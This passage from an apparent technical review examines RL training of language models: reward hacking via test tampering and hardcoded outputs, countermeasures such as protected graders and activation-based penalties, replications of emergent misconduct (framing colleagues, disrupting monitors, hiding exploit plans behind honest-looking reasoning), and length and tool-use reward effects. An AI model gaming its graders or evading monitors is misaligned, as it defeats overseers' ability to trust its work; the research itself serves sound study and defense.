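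| Starting checkpoint | Hack rate, grader protected in training | Hack rate, grader editable in training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9% | 78.9% |

Cheating also displaced real programming skill. When tampering was blocked at test time, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the problems after training with a protected grader and 1.2% after training with an editable one.

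The models went through three phases during training, so hacking didn't rise steadily. From the first step, they replaced the tests in many rollouts, but with real tests that their own programs failed. Since this earned no reward, they turned to solving the problems honestly from about step 10. They rarely succeeded, and from about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, this time with ones that always passed. Both models went through the same phases across five random seeds.

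Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest solutions earned so little reward. To test this, they first gave the models easier problems. Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, although the weaker Llama model did. They then limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to tampering. These results are good evidence that difficulty contributes to hacking during training, as it did in Thaman's tests of finished models.

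### Penalizing shortcuts in the advantage

Wu and Tang also looked for a way to train with the loophole still open. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker took a shortcut, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activations between the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut direction". They could then score each rollout by how far its activations pointed in that direction.

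Their method, Advantage Modification, uses this score to change the reward before GRPO computes advantages. In the more effective of its two forms, the new reward is:

r′ = r × (1 − α · σ(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's shortcut score exceeds the group average, σ is the logistic function, which turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength. (Wu and Tang describe taking the activations at the end of the prompt. Those would be identical for every rollout in a group, so they presumably used activations from the rollout itself.)

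A successful hack that earned 3.5 points and has z = 1 keeps 3.5 × 0.27, or about 0.9 points, when α = 1, since σ(1) is about 0.73. That is still more than the 0.5 points an honest program earns if it compiles but fails the tests. When α = 2, the hack ends up with about −1.6 points, less than the failed attempt. Every rollout above the group average loses at least its entire reward at this setting. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, whose hack rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, with little change at higher values.

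| Starting checkpoint | No countermeasure | Advantage Modification (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% |

Qwen3-4B also solved more problems without hacking, 20.1% instead of 11.5%. Some hacking may have remained because the penalty depends on the group average. If every rollout in a group hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward. Protecting the grader worked much better where Wu and Tang tried it, but their method could be useful when developers don't know where the loopholes are. A simpler alternative, penalizing rollouts that another language model judged to be hacks, did nearly as well as their method, leaving Phi-4-mini at 31.6% and Llama-3.2-3B at 23.6%.

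### Rollouts, learning rate and the order of tasks

Settings unrelated to the grader can also change when hacking becomes common. *SimHack* covers 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models. Most runs use nearly the same tasks, rewards and loophole as Wu and Tang's. The paper defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. A model's hack rate before training predicted onset poorly, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

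Sampling more rollouts per task made reward hacking start at an earlier training step. If a model finds an exploit in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. But a step with 64 rollouts per task also uses four times as much data as one with 16, so starting at an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed fewer attempts to learn the hack.

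Task order also mattered. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then all come late in training, when there are few honest solutions to reward instead of an exploit. This agrees with what Wu and Tang found when they limited the reward for honest work.

To search for better orders, the researchers built a simulator that learns from a few real runs how hacking spreads from task to task. They used it to choose four promising orders, then trained real models with them. On average, these models trained 96.6% longer before hacking took over than models trained with four standard orders. They also solved slightly more problems honestly before that point.

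The effect of the learning rate is less clear. One recipe used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵. Only for this recipe are the errors in predicting onset exactly zero, both for the simulator and for predictions from real runs. That would happen if hacking never became dominant and the final step was recorded as the onset for every run. A lower rate probably delays hacking, but it slows all learning, so it may not make training safer for the same gain in skill.

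These runs also show roughly how much chance matters. The researchers trained ten models with each of eight recipes and used half of the runs to predict the median onset of the other half. The prediction was off by 24% on average, even though the halves differed only by chance. Most other experiments on reward hacking use one to three runs per condition.

### When the reward leaves something out

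In all of these coding experiments, the model cheats by exploiting a faulty check. A reward can also fail by measuring only part of what the designer wants. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in small grid worlds drawn with text characters. Each world has a visible reward, used for training, and a hidden reward that measures the intended behavior.

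In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps around a track, but the visible reward counts only arrow tiles crossed in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models earned about 22 points of visible reward this way but almost no hidden reward. In another environment, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward counts it as a violation either way. The models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. None of the models showed such a gap between the two rewards before training, so training produced it.

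Çağatan and Zhao tried to prevent this by assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history, and rewarding randomness in their choices. None of these worked. They conclude that the models are good enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, so they never discover the intended strategy.

The reward may also explain the Boat Race results. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and earned about 24 points of visible reward, hardly more than the 22 points from stepping back and forth. Even if better exploration had led a small model to the intended route, training would have favored it only slightly. The 14B results are preliminary for both worlds because the researchers ran out of computing budget before those runs converged.

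### From reward hacking to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat its grader might also misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks are public, so others have tried to reproduce the result with open-weight models.

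One replication trained two OLMo 3 models and both gpt-oss models on programming problems with three known loopholes. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others, the model first trained on synthetic documents about the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention them. All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes, but only the OLMo models did when they had just the documents.

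The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the average rate across several tests reached about 4–12% in the best cases and varied a lot between runs. Most of the misconduct came from two tests, in which the model could frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system, so a change in the rate on either test can shift the average considerably. In two OLMo-7B runs that differed only in their random seed, the rates for framing a colleague were 65% and 39%, while no other test exceeded 10%.

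In the two larger models, the documents about reward hacking increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning. Some of the misconduct in those models' runs may therefore come from training on the documents rather than from being rewarded for hacking.

The replication also varied the KL penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint. Most models learned to hack at most of the penalty strengths tested, and a weaker penalty mainly let them learn it faster. The penalty had a clearer effect on the models' reasoning. Two OLMo-7B runs, one with a penalty of 0.02 and one with none, had similar hack rates, but the model trained with the penalty more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted an exploit.

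This could be because the penalty adds up over tokens. An exploit may take only a few lines of code, while openly planning it would change much of the reasoning, so the model can earn the reward with the smallest penalty by keeping its reasoning the same. If so, a KL penalty could make hacking harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning. But the comparison is based on single runs, and the two models had almost the same average rate of misconduct (4.3% with the penalty and 4.0% without).

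Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, the model behind Cursor's Composer, with no KL penalty, no synthetic documents and no hints about loopholes. Both models learned to reward-hack often. They also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, especially coding tasks, but tended to give up if their first idea failed. Before and after training, both scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests for wider misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor.

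The two models also cheated differently on the same tasks. Gpt-oss-120b usually tampered with the tests or read the expected answers from them, and its reasoning often included a plan to cheat. Kimi most often wrote the expected outputs into its program, and Yudelson and Ivanov never saw it state that it was going to cheat. Kimi had been less likely to hack at the start, and on one set of bug-fixing tasks it never discovered the exploit.

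They considered several reasons for the lack of wider misconduct. Inability can't be the reason, because supervised training on insecure code produced such misconduct in both models. Nor can a strong KL penalty, because they didn't use one. The training may have been too short. The absence of synthetic documents may also matter, since these might teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. Without them, and with many different loopholes to exploit, a model may learn a collection of separate tricks.

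Another experiment was designed to provoke misconduct by telling the model during training that hacking was evil and that it must never do it, while still rewarding it for hacking. The model obeyed briefly and then went back to hacking. Its behavior on the other tests didn't change.

Any coding practice might change how a model behaves outside coding. Khursheed and colleagues could also check for this because they used two kinds of training. They measured how often each version of the model lied on MASK, which puts models under pressure to state something they believe is false.

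| Version | Before | After ordinary coding tasks | After hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Value-grounded rules | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Lying increased after both hackable and ordinary training, and for the value-grounded version it increased more after ordinary training. Without the ordinary runs for comparison, the whole increase would have looked like a consequence of reward hacking. Extreme misconduct, such as endorsing violence, stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training.

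### How large the effects are

Training with an exploitable grader can raise the hack rate by almost 100 percentage points. In the experiment that changed only whether the grader was exploitable, the increase was 97 points for Phi-4-mini and 77 for Llama-3.2-3B. It was about 51 and 7 points for the two versions of gpt-oss-20b, where the test was less similar to the training tasks. All of these models had a hack rate below 7% after training without a loophole. The 13-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero is small by comparison, but R1-Zero had never trained with a grader it could edit.

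The starting checkpoint can matter just as much. When eight models were trained with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles and with the same editable checking program, six ended up almost free of hacking and another reached a hacking rate of 60%. Adding a supervised stage in which 1.2% of the examples showed cheating raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate from near zero to 96%. Widespread hacking needed both a loophole and a model that would find it during training.

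Whether a model finds a reward hack also depends on how long it trains. A checkpoint that appears resistant after a few hundred steps may start hacking later, and several of these experiments stopped after 50 to 200 steps. The low hacking rates for models such as Llama-3.1-8B are good evidence about those runs, but a developer who trains for thousands of steps can't count on similar rates.

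## Controlled experiments on answer length

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers longer even when the reward doesn't depend on length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew throughout its training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to check and reconsider its work. Training sometimes reinforces longer reasoning because it solves harder problems. But answers can also grow because of how the algorithm weights tokens, because the grader gives long answers higher scores or doesn't penalize them, or because the length limit is high enough to allow it.

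### Why dividing by length favors long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, A. Its original loss then averages over the tokens in each rollout, which means dividing by the rollout's length. If we ignore the limit on how far one update may go, the weight on each token is:

weight per token = A / (number of tokens in the rollout)

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and is 100 tokens long, each token gets a weight of −0.01. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each token gets only −0.001, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, each token of a shorter one gets a stronger push upward. Dividing by answer length therefore favors short correct answers and long wrong ones.

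Liu and colleagues show that this division doesn't follow from the goal of training, which is to raise the expected reward. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over the tokens. The direction that raises the expected reward most steeply is the average, over many rollouts, of:

(reward − baseline) × (sum over tokens of the gradient of log probability)

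The baseline can be the group's mean reward. This expression does not divide by the length of the answer. The researchers' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation. In code, it divides by a constant instead of the length, such as the maximum number of tokens in a rollout. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong answers above gets a weight of −0.001.

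The same bias affects many PPO runs. The PPO formula doesn't divide by length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues checked do, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. We therefore can't tell how a recipe's loss treated length just from knowing which algorithm it used.

To measure how the loss affects answer length, one experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both losses. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five math tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote substantially shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy, though the paper's main text gives no figure for the reduction. A Llama-3.2-3B model with extra math pretraining showed the same contrast.

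The derivation predicts shorter wrong answers. The bias may also help explain why Hochlehnert and colleagues found a stronger link between length and error in models trained with reinforcement learning than in supervised ones. But Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, one by length and one by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails, which could also affect length. The experiment alone therefore doesn't prove that removing the length division made wrong answers shorter.

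### Ring-Zero and the opposite remedy

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained base models of 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They wanted long reasoning at first, so they began with a token-level loss, which adds up the loss over all tokens without dividing by answer length. Answers kept growing, even on simple questions that the model already got right on its first attempt. The researchers call this "length inertia" and blame the token-level loss for giving long answers too much credit. To control length, they switched to a sample-level loss, which divides by answer length, in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

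They also compared the two losses directly on the 104-billion-parameter model. The token-level loss made answers much longer, while the sample-level loss, which includes the division, kept their length flat. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, removing the division had restrained length.

It helps to write out the weights for answers with an advantage of 1:

| Loss | Each token of a 100-token answer | Each token of a 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
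|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-level (original GRPO) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO, constant of 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Token-level | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Dr. GRPO and the token-level loss treat length the same way, apart from a constant factor. Both give the long answer ten times the total weight of the short one. Liu and colleagues object to the unequal token weights in the first row, while Tang and colleagues object to the unequal answer weights in the last. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct, and no loss can weight all tokens equally and all answers equally when the answers differ in length.

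The token-level loss strengthens whatever relationship exists between length and success. It doesn't favor long answers in general, because a long wrong answer also gets ten times the total penalty of a short one. A large base model that starts out writing brief answers to hard problems may succeed more often when it writes more, in which case this loss quickly lengthens its answers. If longer attempts mostly fail, the token-level loss shortens answers, while the sample-level loss only weakly discourages each token of those failures.

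This hypothesis would reconcile the two results, since much of the extra length in Qwen2.5-1.5B was in wrong answers. But the two projects also differed in model size, algorithm and length limits, any of which could have contributed to the difference in results. A direct test would check whether the longer rollouts within each group succeed more often.

Answers to simple questions also grow longer, although neither loss acts directly on questions that every rollout gets right. This growth probably carries over from harder questions, because the same parameters produce both sets of answers.

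### Stopping rules and length limits

A grader can cause responses to grow longer by failing to check where the answer ends. Tang and colleagues compared two format rules on the 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule required only that the reasoning appear between two markers. The stricter rule also required markers around the answer and required the model to stop immediately after the last one. Under the looser rule, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the outputs and found endless garbled text after the answers. The stricter rule prevented this by giving credit only to rollouts that stopped properly.

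The garbled text earned no reward and no penalty. When a correct answer followed by garbled text scored above the group average, training reinforced the garbled text along with the answer. In a simple token count, this would look like verbosity, although the model wasn't reasoning any longer than before.

Loose rules can also make reasoning too short. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on logic puzzles. Under their early rules, the models sometimes skipped the reasoning section or filled it with a placeholder such as "thinking process here". The researchers tightened the rules until each marker had to appear exactly once and in the right order, and they gave 1 point for a correct format and −1 for an incorrect one.

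The length limit itself strongly affects answer length. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the 104-billion-parameter model's answers were on average nearly twice as long as with 16,000, but earned only slightly more reward. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model uses the extra tokens whether a problem is easy or hard. The average can't show this, because a large increase on hard problems alone would also raise it. The lower limit also penalizes long answers, because a rollout that reaches it without stopping earns nothing under the stricter format rule.

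Changing only the training length limit can roughly double the length of a model's answers. Differences in answer length between sibling models such as Open-RS3 and STILL-3, which trained under very different limits, may therefore partly reflect those limits. The limit can also affect growth within a single run. Tang and colleagues doubled it every 800 steps in their main run, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so some of the steady growth in answer length may follow that schedule.

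### Longer answers without better ones

*Logic-RL* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out who is who. During the first 1,000 steps of training, the model's answers grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens. Its average accuracy rose from 19% before training to 89% at the end. This looks like evidence that longer reasoning produced the improvement.

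Xie and colleagues then compared two other runs that shared a base model and an algorithm. In one, accuracy improved while answers became slightly shorter. In the other, answers grew steadily but accuracy didn't improve. The runs also differed in training settings and puzzle difficulty, so we can't tell what caused the contrast. But they do show that accuracy and answer length don't always rise together.

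Counting words associated with careful reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Answers containing "verify" scored higher than answers without it, but those containing "recheck" scored lower. Scores also varied with spelling, and were higher for answers with "re-evaluate" and lower for those with "reevaluate", which the model almost never wrote. These are correlations within one model's answers, and a word like "recheck" may appear more often when an answer is already going wrong.

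A more direct test is to reward length itself. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, the report on STILL-3, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) tried adding rewards for longer answers and for reasoning steps such as verification. They conclude that length is a consequence of improvement, not its cause, and that rewarding it may lead to reward hacking without making the model reason better. A model can earn a length reward by padding its answers.

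Some settings that don't explicitly control length still increased both length and accuracy. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found that each of three changes had this effect: updating the model only on rollouts from its current version, sampling 64 rollouts per question instead of 8, and raising the sampling temperature to 1.2. All three encourage exploration, so the model is more likely to find a long solution that works. Higher temperatures can also produce repetition and gibberish, so not all the extra tokens are useful. The learning rate seems to matter less, since Tang and colleagues got very similar lengths and rewards with three rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶.

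### Graders that prefer long answers

For open-ended requests, the grader is usually another model, and such graders tend to prefer longer answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the *SimpleRL-Zoo* group) studied how this preference affects reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math, science and ordinary chat requests, and used a reward model to score the chat responses from −5 to 5. The trained model wrote its reasoning and its answer in separate sections. On chat requests, the answers quickly grew longer while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

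The researchers then added two length penalties for chat requests. One applies to long answers. The other depends on y, the length of the answer minus the length of the reasoning:

- If y is at most 512 tokens, the penalty is 0.
- If y is between 512 and 2,048 tokens, the penalty is (512 − y) / 1,536.
- If y is above 2,048 tokens, the penalty is −1.

With both penalties, reasoning and answers grew longer together, but the answers were shorter than in the run without penalties. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had begun to reason about general requests.

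A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that the penalty effectively rewards the model for writing longer reasoning sections, whatever they contain. Suppose the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and a 1,500-token answer. Then y is 1,300 and the penalty is about −0.51. If the model adds 800 tokens of reasoning, y falls to 500 and the penalty disappears. Because length penalties count double in the total reward, those 800 tokens raise it by about 1.03 points. The comparison between the two runs covers only length, not response quality.

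Another run makes padding a more plausible explanation. When the researchers trained on chat requests alone, with the penalties still in place, both sections grew abnormally fast after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. They say the extra text added length without substantive reasoning. When the training also included math and science, the sections grew gradually, perhaps because padding doesn't help the model reach a correct answer on those tasks.

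More detailed grading can create the same pressure. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each question and checked the model's responses against it. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, and the researchers found that it tended to become overlong. They therefore added a term to the reward:

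δ × (1 − length / L)

L is a fixed reference length, and δ sets the strength. The 1 is the same for every rollout, so in GRPO only differences in length within a group matter.

### Training for shorter answers

Yu and colleagues tested several values of δ on three sets of audio questions. The row for δ = 0 comes from a run that used the same evolving criteria but no length term.

| δ | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
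|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| 0.05 | 77.4% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| 0.10 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.15 | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| 0.20 | 77.2% | 64.4% | 64.7% |

They conclude that a moderate penalty prevents overthinking, while a stronger one removes reasoning that the model needs. That's plausible, but the differences are small. MMAU and MMAR have 1,000 questions each, so one percentage point is ten questions, and the weakest penalty did worse than no penalty on two of the three tests. The results support the claim that penalties in this range do little harm better than the claim that 0.15 is the best value.

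The value of δ matters only when rollouts also differ in correctness or in the criteria they meet, because GRPO cancels the scale of the rewards.

The results for L1-Max and for Moonshot's alternating token budget are clearer evidence that training can shorten answers at little cost in accuracy.

Developers can also teach brevity by example. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, kept the shortest correct one and had the model remove any parts it considered redundant. They fine-tuned the original base model on the results. This made the reasoning much more concise, and the trillion-parameter model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. Brevity may not have caused the gain, since the examples were also all correct, and starting again from the base model removed numerical errors that had built up during training.

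Xie and colleagues had less success with a similar method, fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly, and the model increasingly failed on slightly altered versions of puzzles it had solved, a sign of memorization. One possible reason is that a weak model's short correct answers include lucky guesses, since a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers. Selecting short answers is safer once a model can solve the problems reliably, as the Ring models could after their first stage.

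### How much of the extra length is useful

The best way to measure how much of an answer's length is useful is to see how much accuracy the model loses when it writes less. In the final stage of training, Tang and colleagues taught the trillion-parameter model to work in three modes, with limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. A system prompt selects the mode. The table gives average token counts and scores on AIME and HMMT, another high-school math competition.

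| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Going from the low mode to the medium one added about 5,700 tokens and 22 points on each exam. Going from medium to high added another 12,700 tokens, but only 0.6 points on AIME and 4.3 on HMMT, the harder exam. Much of the length up to about 8,000 tokens was therefore useful reasoning, while most of the rest made little difference on AIME. The researchers note that training the three modes together slightly weakened the high one, so these figures may understate what very long reasoning can achieve.

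The extra length that Dr. GRPO prevented is the part of verbosity we can most confidently attribute to the loss. It was largely in wrong answers and brought no gain in accuracy. The size of this effect probably varies a lot between recipes, since the same division by length kept answer length flat in the Ring model. The garbled text and overlong chat answers were responses to the grader. A different loss might have slowed them, but changing what earns reward is the reliable remedy.

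The three causes can also strengthen one another, so we can't assign each a fixed share of a model's tokens. A high length limit leaves room for padding, a lenient grader doesn't penalize it, and the loss determines how strongly training reinforces it. None of these experiments varied all three together. When two sibling models give answers of different lengths, their limits or stopping rules are therefore as plausible an explanation as how thoroughly they reason.

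## Controlled experiments on persistence in tool use

Agents can exhaust a budget without writing long answers, because every tool call takes time and adds text to the context. Several research groups have studied what makes agents keep calling tools by changing the reward, the training tasks or the supervised examples while keeping the rest of the recipe the same.

### Rewards for progress and efficiency

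In *ASTRA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on questions that break down into several sub-tasks. A language model wrote a small Python tool for each sub-task that needed one, and the researchers kept the tool only if running it produced the right answer. In training, the agent had to pick these tools from a set that included irrelevant ones. A rollout ended when the agent stopped calling tools, reached 32 turns or ran out of tokens.

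The reward depends on the number of sub-tasks in the question (n), the number the agent solved (s) and the number of tool calls it made (c):

- Recall is s / n, the share of the sub-tasks it solved.
- Precision is s / c, the number it solved per call.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2s / (n + c).

(Search agents often use an F1 reward too, but theirs compares the words of two answers.) For a question with four sub-tasks, the three rewards work out as follows:

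| Rollout | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all four in 12 calls | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Solves two in two calls | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Solves one in one call | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Solves all four in four calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tian and colleagues used F1 for their released models. They also trained with recall alone and with precision alone, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same data and settings. With recall alone, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. With precision alone, the number dropped sharply, and training also collapsed, but later. With F1, the number of turns stayed stable.

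The formulas explain the direction of each change. Suppose one more call has probability q of solving another sub-task. Under recall, the call raises the expected reward whenever q is above zero, and a useless call doesn't lower the reward. Under precision, the call raises the expected reward only if q exceeds s / c. An agent that has solved two sub-tasks in two calls would have to be certain of solving the next one just to keep its expected reward from falling, and it could have earned the maximum reward by solving one sub-task and stopping. Under F1, q has to exceed s / (n + c), which is half the current reward. After two sub-tasks in two calls, any chance above one in three is enough.

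F1 also gives the agent a reason to stop, since every call after the last sub-task lowers the reward. But it can favor stopping too early. Solving two of the four sub-tasks in two calls earns more than solving all four in 12, and solving all four earns more only if it takes fewer than eight calls.

Reinforcement learning with the F1 reward made the released models better at using tools without making them noticeably more persistent. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool calling, the 14B model's score rose from 48.5% to 58.1%, while its average number of steps per sub-task went from 3.1 to 3.2. The 32B model's score rose from 52.1% to 64.3%, and its average stayed at 3.1 steps.

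The choice of tools in the environment also mattered. The model did worse when the researchers removed irrelevant tools from training than when they mixed them in by either of two methods. They suggest that an agent trained with only useful tools never learns which calls to skip.

*ASTRA* shows the turn counts only as curves and reports no repeat runs with other random seeds, so the size of these changes is uncertain. Their direction is more convincing because the two simpler rewards pushed the number of turns in opposite directions, as expected from their formulas.

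### Search agents that don't finish

A reward can affect persistence even if it depends only on the final answer and not on tool calls. Jayadas and colleagues compared three such rewards on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model searched Wikipedia to answer questions that need several linked facts, with a limit of 10 turns and 8,192 tokens. The three rewards led to very different rates of unfinished searches.

| Reward | Wrong answer that shares words with the right one | Well-formed answer that shares no words | No answer | Aborted rollouts in testing |
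|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.8% |
| Word overlap | between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.7% |
| Word overlap with a floor | between 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 5.0% |

A rollout counts as aborted if it uses up its turns or produces no readable answer. The percentages combine three seeds and four sets of multi-step questions, totaling 67,569 rollouts per reward. Almost all aborted rollouts under exact match had used the maximum number of searches.

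The researchers give call counts throughout training for only one seed, the one that trained longest. The model began with about 6.5 searches per question. By the end it made 3.4 with the word-overlap reward, 4.3 with the floor added and 6.2 with exact match. In the exact-match run, the model searched less in the middle of training, then more again by the end.

The share of training rollouts that hit the token limit fell to about 1% for all three seeds with partial credit, but was still 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% at the end of the exact-match runs.

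When they did answer, the exact-match models were right about as often as the others. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for word overlap and 34.1% for word overlap with the floor. Each model finished a different set of questions, but these percentages suggest that the exact-match models lost points mainly by failing to finish.

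Searching less also doesn't explain the other models' accuracy, since checkpoints that made more tool calls tended to score higher in seven of the nine runs. The exact-match model at the longest-trained seed improved from 24.9% to 31.8% as it returned to searching more, so some of those searches may have been useful.

### Why exact match might cause this

Jayadas and colleagues propose that an exact-match reward gives the model too little to learn from. They sampled five rollouts per question, and GRPO learns only from differences in reward within each group of five. Early in training, just under 5% of answers matched exactly. If every rollout had that chance of matching, all five would fail nearly 80% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. The true share is probably higher, because failures cluster on hard questions. Partial credit can still separate five wrong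 answers if some are closer to correct than others.

They didn't record how much rewards varied within groups, so this remains a hypothesis. Two measurements are consistent with it. The exact-match runs had the smallest parameter updates at every seed, and at two of the three seeds the model's choices hadn't become more predictable by the end. But the problem should shrink as the model improves. At the peak exact-match rate of about 21%, only about 31% of groups would have no success by the same calculation. A weak signal therefore doesn't easily explain why one model went back to long searches late in training.

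They also propose that the token limit acts as a hidden length penalty. A rollout that reaches the limit without answering gets no reward, so the model can raise its reward by searching less and finishing. At the start of training, more than 60% of rollouts reached the limit. But under exact match, a wrong answer also gets no reward, so finishing helps only when the answer is right.

The floor has a much stronger effect. Suppose four rollouts finish with badly wrong answers and the fifth runs out of tokens. Under exact match, all five earn 0 and the model learns nothing. With the floor, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which give advantages of +0.5 for each finished rollout and −2 for the unfinished one. These advantages train the model to finish even though it hasn't yet found a good answer. This fits the abort rates, which are lowest with the floor and highest with exact match.

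The evidence for a hidden penalty is correlational. In the runs with partial credit, rewards were lower when more rollouts hit the token limit. In the exact-match runs, this relationship was much weaker at one seed but just as strong at another. The researchers didn't train with a different token limit, which would have tested for the penalty directly. They also didn't train the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, so the tendency toward shorter searches may have come partly from Alibaba's post-training. Larger groups are also untested. More attempts per question would make an all-zero group less likely, even under exact match.

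### When partial credit stops an agent from answering

Partial credit can also have the opposite result. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Jayadas and colleagues discuss, compared rewards for search agents with at least 3 billion parameters. Agents rewarded for word overlap alone did worse than those rewarded for exact match, because they stopped giving final answers. Word overlap did better than exact match only after the researchers added a penalty on the agent's actions.

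The reward formula alone doesn't explain why the agent avoided answering. An agent gets 0 for saying nothing and at least 0 for any answer, so silence never scores higher than an attempt. The cause must lie in how these scores affected training or in some other part of the setup. The lack of a floor can't be the whole cause, because the 0.8B model trained on plain word overlap also had no floor but kept answering.

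Model size doesn't easily explain the collapse. Jayadas and colleagues note that the R1-Searcher project, which used a 7B model, also found that word overlap worked better than exact match. The projects used different models, data and training settings, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find the trigger. Until someone does, a developer who switches to partial credit should track how often the agent gives an answer at all. The average number of searches might not reveal the problem, because an agent that never answers may either search until its budget runs out or end its turn.

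### Different training tasks under the same reward

The tasks can change persistence even when the reward formula stays the same. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes eight reinforcement-learning runs from OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project for training coding and terminal agents. All eight started from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on another model's bug-fixing records. The runs differed only in the source of their tasks. They all used the same algorithm and settings, and a rollout earned its reward only if it passed the task's checks.

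The detailed behavioral analysis covers two of the runs. One used short programming-contest problems, each asking for a single Python function. The other used freelance-style jobs checked by a language model.

| Change during training | Contest problems | Freelance jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per attempt | +31% | −8% |
| Turns per attempt | +32% | −11% |
| Thinking tokens per attempt | +116% | −42% |
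| Phrases that signal self-correction | +81% | −59% |

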